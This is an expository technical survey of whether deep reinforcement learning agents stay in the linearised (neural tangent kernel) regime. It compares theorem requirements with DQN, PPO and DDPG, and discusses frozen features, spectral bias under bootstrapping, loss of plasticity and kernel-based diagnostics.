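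The kernel matrix can lose rank during training while its cosine similarity to the initial matrix stays high. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, the wide two-layer ReLU network has a kernel matrix with 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose training makes the gradients at the two inputs identical, so that every entry becomes 1/2. The eigenvalues are then 1 and 0, and a small update changes the network's values at the two inputs by the same amount. The cosine similarity between the old and new matrices is still 0.89.

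### Agents beside the theorems

In 2015, Mnih and co-authors trained the deep Q-network (DQN) on Atari games, and in 2017, Schulman and co-authors trained PPO agents on simulated robots. Both used γ = 0.99. The table compares them with the theorems from earlier sections, with B = 1. The row for neural TD learning assumes ten-dimensional inputs and a typical error of about 0.3, and the row for natural policy gradient sets every constant to 1.

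| Setting | Hidden width | Training length |
|---|---|---|
| DQN on Atari | 512 in the last hidden layer | 12.5 million updates |
| PPO on simulated robots | two layers of 64 | about 490 policy updates |
| Theorem for neural TD learning, ReLU network in a ball | more than 10¹⁸ | at least 2.5 billion samples |
| Theorem for neural natural policy gradient | about 10¹⁶ | 490 policy updates |

Achiam and colleagues gave 32 to 256 units per layer as the range used in earlier work on robot control. More recent agents are wider. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) uses 1,024 units per layer in both networks of SAC, an actor–critic method. That is still far below the mildest requirement for neural TD learning, which is 3 × 10¹¹ neurons with a separate limit on each neuron.

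Real agents could stay in the linearised regime despite these gaps, because the theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Step sizes are better evidence that they leave it. In its first step, the Adam optimiser moves every weight that has a non-zero gradient by the learning rate. In the two-layer network with 512 neurons and ten-dimensional inputs, a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, a common choice for PPO on Atari, moves the vector of 5,120 weights a distance of 0.018. The network would reach B = 1 after 56 steps of that length in the same direction, or about 3,100 in random directions, while DQN makes 12.5 million updates.

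At a fixed learning rate, widening the network does not keep it close to its linearisation, because each Adam step changes the output by an amount that grows like √m, where m is the width. A network 100 times as wide moves its outputs 10 times as far per step. To stay in the linearised regime, the learning rate has to shrink like 1/√m. In *From Ticks to Flows*, Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris (2026) assume this scaling when they analyse linearised actor–critic agents, and acknowledge that it makes learning too slow compared with realistic settings.

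### Agents with linearised or frozen features

The most direct test is in the 2025 paper by Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris. They trained DDPG, an actor–critic method for continuous actions, to make a simulated cheetah run. One version used an ordinary two-layer policy network and the other used its linearisation. Both trained only the first layer of the policy. The difference in final reward shrank towards zero as the networks got wider. Above 32,768 neurons, the average rewards over 16 random seeds matched throughout training.

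The theorems predict this agreement, and the experiment confirms it for a real control task with an ordinary optimiser. But the experiment covers one task and linearises only the policy, and the agents match at a width 64 times that of DQN's last hidden layer. The difference at smaller widths suggests that networks of common size do not behave like their linearisations.

The same paper tests a prediction of the linearised theory on ordinary agents. For deterministic environments, it proves that the states a very wide linearised policy can reach within a short time lie close to a surface of at most 2d_a + 1 dimensions, where d_a is the number of action dimensions. The cheetah has six joints to control, so its limit is 13. In four robot tasks, the states visited by trained DDPG agents had an estimated dimension below the limit for each task. This is weak evidence for linearisation, because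 a robot that settles into a regular gait traces a closed loop in state space whatever its policy network.

The 2026 paper by Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris linearises the critic as well. The task is to push a state back to the origin, with a penalty proportional to its squared distance from the origin, in 1, 2, 8 and 32 dimensions. Averaged over 20 seeds, the agent learned a near-optimal policy in each case. The task requires little of the features, though. There is no penalty for pushing hard, so the best policy is to push against the state about as hard as the limits allow, and a steep linear function cut off at those limits does nearly that.

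The paper's theory describes how one gradient step changes the whole path of states the agent visits, which fixed-policy theories leave out. This description needs only five quantities: the state, the action, the value estimate, the rate at which the action changes with the state, and the rate at which the value estimate changes with time. Its error is of order 1/√m. The theorem covers one-dimensional states and actions, and a simulation of its equations closely followed an actual training run.

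Some researchers set up their agents to stay in the linearised regime. *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the tangent kernel to predict how an update will change the policy. To keep this prediction accurate, it trains a policy network with 5,000 hidden neurons at a learning rate of 0.0001. The tests, on the small control tasks CartPole and Lunar Lander, were meant to demonstrate the constraints, so they do not show what the agent loses by staying close to its initial weights.

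St-Arnaud and colleagues went furthest by replacing the Q-network with the exact solution for an infinitely wide one, but they did not compare this kernel agent's rewards with those of an ordinary network. Scaling up such a comparison would take a lot of computation because the solution keeps a set of coefficients for every past batch. After DQN's 12.5 million updates on 32 transitions each, one prediction would take 400 million kernel evaluations, unless the program merges repeated transitions.

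An experiment that needs less compute freezes the early layers of the network at their random initial weights and trains only the later ones. It tests random features rather than tangent features, so it bears on the theorems only indirectly. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO agents with frozen convolutional layers scored between +16 and +20 on the Atari game Pong, where the maximum is 21. In another game, the best of four frozen agents reached 355, against about 400 with trained layers. The Pong result did not hold in a different PPO implementation with random repeats of the previous action, where five frozen agents scored between −11.5 and −0.9.

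The trained layers of these agents also changed a great deal. In the successful Pong agents, only 3 to 8 neurons (5–12%) were still active in the first layer after the frozen ones. Linearisation requires most ReLU neurons to keep their initial pattern of activity, so a layer with this many inactive neurons has left the linearised regime. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) studies the same loss of active neurons on Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders.

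Supervised learning has had more systematic comparisons of lazy and feature training. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) trained the same architectures in both regimes on 10,000 images. Fully connected networks usually generalised better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks tended to do better when their features changed. If this carries over to reinforcement learning, fully connected agents that take a few joint angles as input should lose less from linearisation than convolutional agents that learn from Atari screens, and the agreement on the cheetah task would not extend to Atari.

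There appears to be no published measurement of how far PPO's tangent kernel moves from its initial value, and no published comparison of DQN on Atari with frozen tangent features. Width experiments in reinforcement learning usually keep the standard initialisation and tune the learning rate, so they do not separate the effect of width from that of the scaling. The closest substitute is Tian and colleagues' experiment on fixed policies, in which the gradients moved measurably from their initial values within a few thousand steps.

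### Why reinforcement learning moves the weights further

In supervised learning, a network starts from random weights and fits one fixed set of targets. In reinforcement learning, the targets and the policy change with the value estimates, and the data change with the policy. Each change creates a new regression problem, which the network starts with the weights it learned on the previous one.

Even a linearised network moves further under these conditions. On a fixed data set, its displacement from the initial weights depends only on its current values on that data, so changing targets do not add distance by themselves. But when the policy stops visiting some states, their old values remain in the weights. The agent may then need to learn a high value for a state similar to one with an outdated low value. Giving similar inputs different values requires a large change in the weights, so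 outdated values increase the radius that training needs.

In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) analyse these restarts for repeated regression on a growing replay buffer of past experience. They identify two ways a network can lose its ability to learn.

Proofs that wide networks reach zero training error require the kernel matrix on the data to have full rank at the start of training and to stay stable. Random initial weights guarantee full rank with probability 1, but weights carried over from a previous regression do not. The rank may still be full in practice. A network that stayed in the linearised regime would keep its initial kernel from one regression to the next.

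The gradient can shrink as episodes accumulate. After k episodes, the newest one makes up 1/k of the data. If the previous regression reached its minimum, the gradient on the older data is zero there, so the new gradient comes only from the newest episode and is 1/k as large as that episode alone would produce. This holds exactly only for the last step of an episode, where there is no bootstrapping. At earlier steps, changes in the bootstrapped targets add a second term that need not shrink in this way. With a fixed-size buffer, the decline stops once the buffer is full.

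Their remedy, sample weight decay, draws recent transitions more often. A transition's weight falls linearly with its age until it reaches a minimum. For example, if the weight starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 every 100,000 steps to a minimum of 0.1, a transition from 500,000 steps ago is half as likely to be drawn as a new one.

Wu and colleagues tested this method with three standard algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games. It raised the interquartile mean score, which ignores the best and worst quarter of runs, by 13.7% to 30.1%. The gain was largest on a task in which a simulated humanoid has to run, with five gradient updates per environment step. On that task, the method also did better than three existing remedies that reset or perturb parts of the network, and combining it with one of them worked best.

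As a check, they reversed the weighting so that old data counted more, which gave smaller gradients and worse scores than uniform sampling. This supports their claim that old data slow learning, but the smaller gradients may not have caused the worse scores. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a uniformly smaller gradient need not produce smaller steps. Recent data also match the current policy better, which helps a value network for reasons unrelated to trainability. They measured trainability from the gradients of individual neurons, so the experiments do not test the argument about the kernel's rank.

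### Slow learning of rapidly varying values

The kernel's eigenvalues also determine which parts of a value function a network learns first, and this prediction from the linear model is useful even for networks that do not stay linear.

If the input is a point on a circle and the data cover the circle evenly, any error is a sum of waves. In a wide two-layer ReLU network with frozen targets, each expected update multiplies a wave that rises and falls k times around the circle by 1 − ηλ_k, where λ_k is the corresponding eigenvalue of the kernel. The kernel formula gives λ₂ = 0.056, λ₄ = 0.0077 and λ₁₆ = 0.00040, so the network learns the wave with k = 2 about 140 times as fast as the one with k = 16. With η = 0.1, 10,000 updates remove nearly all of the k = 2 wave and a third of the k = 16 wave.

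Bootstrapping changes these rates. Suppose the angle takes a random step with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians each time, and the targets follow the current estimates. The average TD update then corrects wave k at the rate

λ_k (1 − γρ_k), where ρ_k = e^(−k²/200)

Here ρ_k is the share of the wave that survives in the expected value of the next state. For k = 2 this share is 0.98, so the target carries nearly the same error as the estimate and the correction is weak. For k = 16 it is 0.28. With γ = 0.99 the rates are 0.0017 and 0.00029, a ratio of 6 instead of 140. High-frequency waves are still learned more slowly, but bootstrapping slows the low-frequency ones so much that the difference is modest. The ratio is 140 while a target network keeps the targets fixed.

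Yang, Ajay and Agrawal drew attention to this problem in value learning in 2022. They passed the inputs through sines and cosines before the first layer, which raises the kernel's eigenvalues for high frequencies. Their agents learned faster on difficult robot control tasks, and on some of them did not need a target network. Learning fine detail faster also makes a correction at one state spread less to others, which reduces both interference and generalisation. This trade-off may explain why Achiam and colleagues' sine networks generally earned less reward than ReLU networks.

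### Loss of trainability

Kumar and co-authors reported in 2021 that the features of Q-networks lose rank during training. They counted how many of the largest singular values of the last hidden layer's feature matrix are needed to reach 99% of the sum of all of them. The count fell with more gradient steps, and lower counts tended to go with worse scores. Lyle and co-authors showed in 2022 that networks trained on a sequence of changing targets become worse at fitting new ones. Researchers now call this loss of plasticity, and in severe cases the network stops learning.

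Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, use a linearised ReLU network to explain it. If a task lasts K gradient steps, an error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor (1 − ηλ)^K. To reduce it to a fraction q, the eigenvalue has to be at least about

ln(1/q)/(ηK)

Prakash and colleagues call the eigenvalues above this threshold fast and the others slow. A network can learn a new task in time only if its initial error is small or lies almost entirely along directions with fast eigenvalues. In the circle example, with η = 0.1, K = 10,000 and q = 0.001, the threshold is 0.0069. The eigenvalue for waves with k = 4 is just above it, and those for waves with k = 6 or more are below it.

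When a linearised network is trained on the squared error, its kernel on a given set of inputs never changes, so the directions in which the error shrinks quickly cannot disappear. If an ordinary value network loses trainability on new inputs and targets that are no harder than the old ones, it must have left the linearised regime. Prakash and colleagues make this point with Permuted MNIST, a sequence of tasks that use the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently each time. Shuffling leaves the infinite-width kernel unchanged, so the new tasks cannot have caused the decline.

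With a softmax output, as in image classification or a policy that chooses among actions, the kernel is instead combined with a weight of the form p(1−p), where p is the predicted probability. This weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, so a network whose predicted probability rises from 0.5 to 0.999 learns 250 times more slowly, even if its features have not changed. In a linearised network with 1,000 neurons, the number of fast eigenvalues of this weighted kernel correlated with training accuracy across tasks. By the same argument, a linearised PPO actor could lose trainability when its policy becomes nearly deterministic.

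In ordinary networks, Prakash and colleagues tracked the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose main part has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the weighted kernel. On a long sequence of image classification tasks, the eigenvalues were broadly spread at the start of task 50, but by the start of task 300 most had collapsed towards zero, leaving only a few large ones. Adding a penalty on large weights and a reward for high feature rank preserved trainability on all four of their benchmarks. The weight penalty alone worked on most of them, and the feature-rank reward alone worked on none. Only one benchmark involves reinforcement learning, a simulated ant on ground whose friction keeps changing, so there is much less evidence for agents than for classifiers.

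A penalty on large weights is similar to the projection in the convergence proofs but softer, since both limit how far the weights can move. In 2023, Saurabh Kumar and co-authors proposed penalising the distance from the initial weights, which matches the projection more closely. Lyle and co-authors found in 2024 that limiting the size of the weights works best together with layer normalisation, which suggests that several mechanisms contribute to the loss of plasticity.

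### The kernel as a local diagnostic

Most of this evidence counts against the theorems' assumption that the initial kernel governs all of training, but not against the first-order formula for one update, which uses the kernel at the current weights.

In Yue and colleagues' experiments on offline Q-learning, the neural tangent kernel settled into a steady shape only partway through training, so the initial kernel did not describe later training. Yet an eigenvalue test on the settled kernel still predicted which runs would diverge.

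The local formula fails for large steps and for kernels that keep changing. It also needs an adjustment for Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately, so the inner product has to use the rescaled gradients.

Summarising the kernel by a single number, such as its rank, can also be misleading. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, construct a network whose kernel has almost full rank but which cannot learn. The example uses 100 mutually orthogonal inputs and a two-layer ReLU network with output weights of zero. The hidden neurons are active on the first 98 inputs and inactive on the last two. The targets are 0 for the first 98 inputs, and +1 and −1 for the last two. The kernel has rank 98 out of 100. But the only errors are on the last two inputs, where no neuron is active, so all gradients are zero and gradient descent never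 changes the weights. With random hidden weights and enough neurons, a single gradient step would remove nearly all of the error.

The full kernel does show the problem. If e is the vector of errors, gradient descent reduces the squared error at a rate proportional to eᵀΘe, and this quantity is zero here. The rank does not show this because it does not depend on e. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses the targets, combining the strength of the gradient with how consistent it is across samples. In two standard tests of continual learning, they used it to rank saved networks by how well each would learn a task, and the rankings were more reliable than those from measures that do not use the targets. Both tests use supervised tasks, without bootstrapping or a changing policy.
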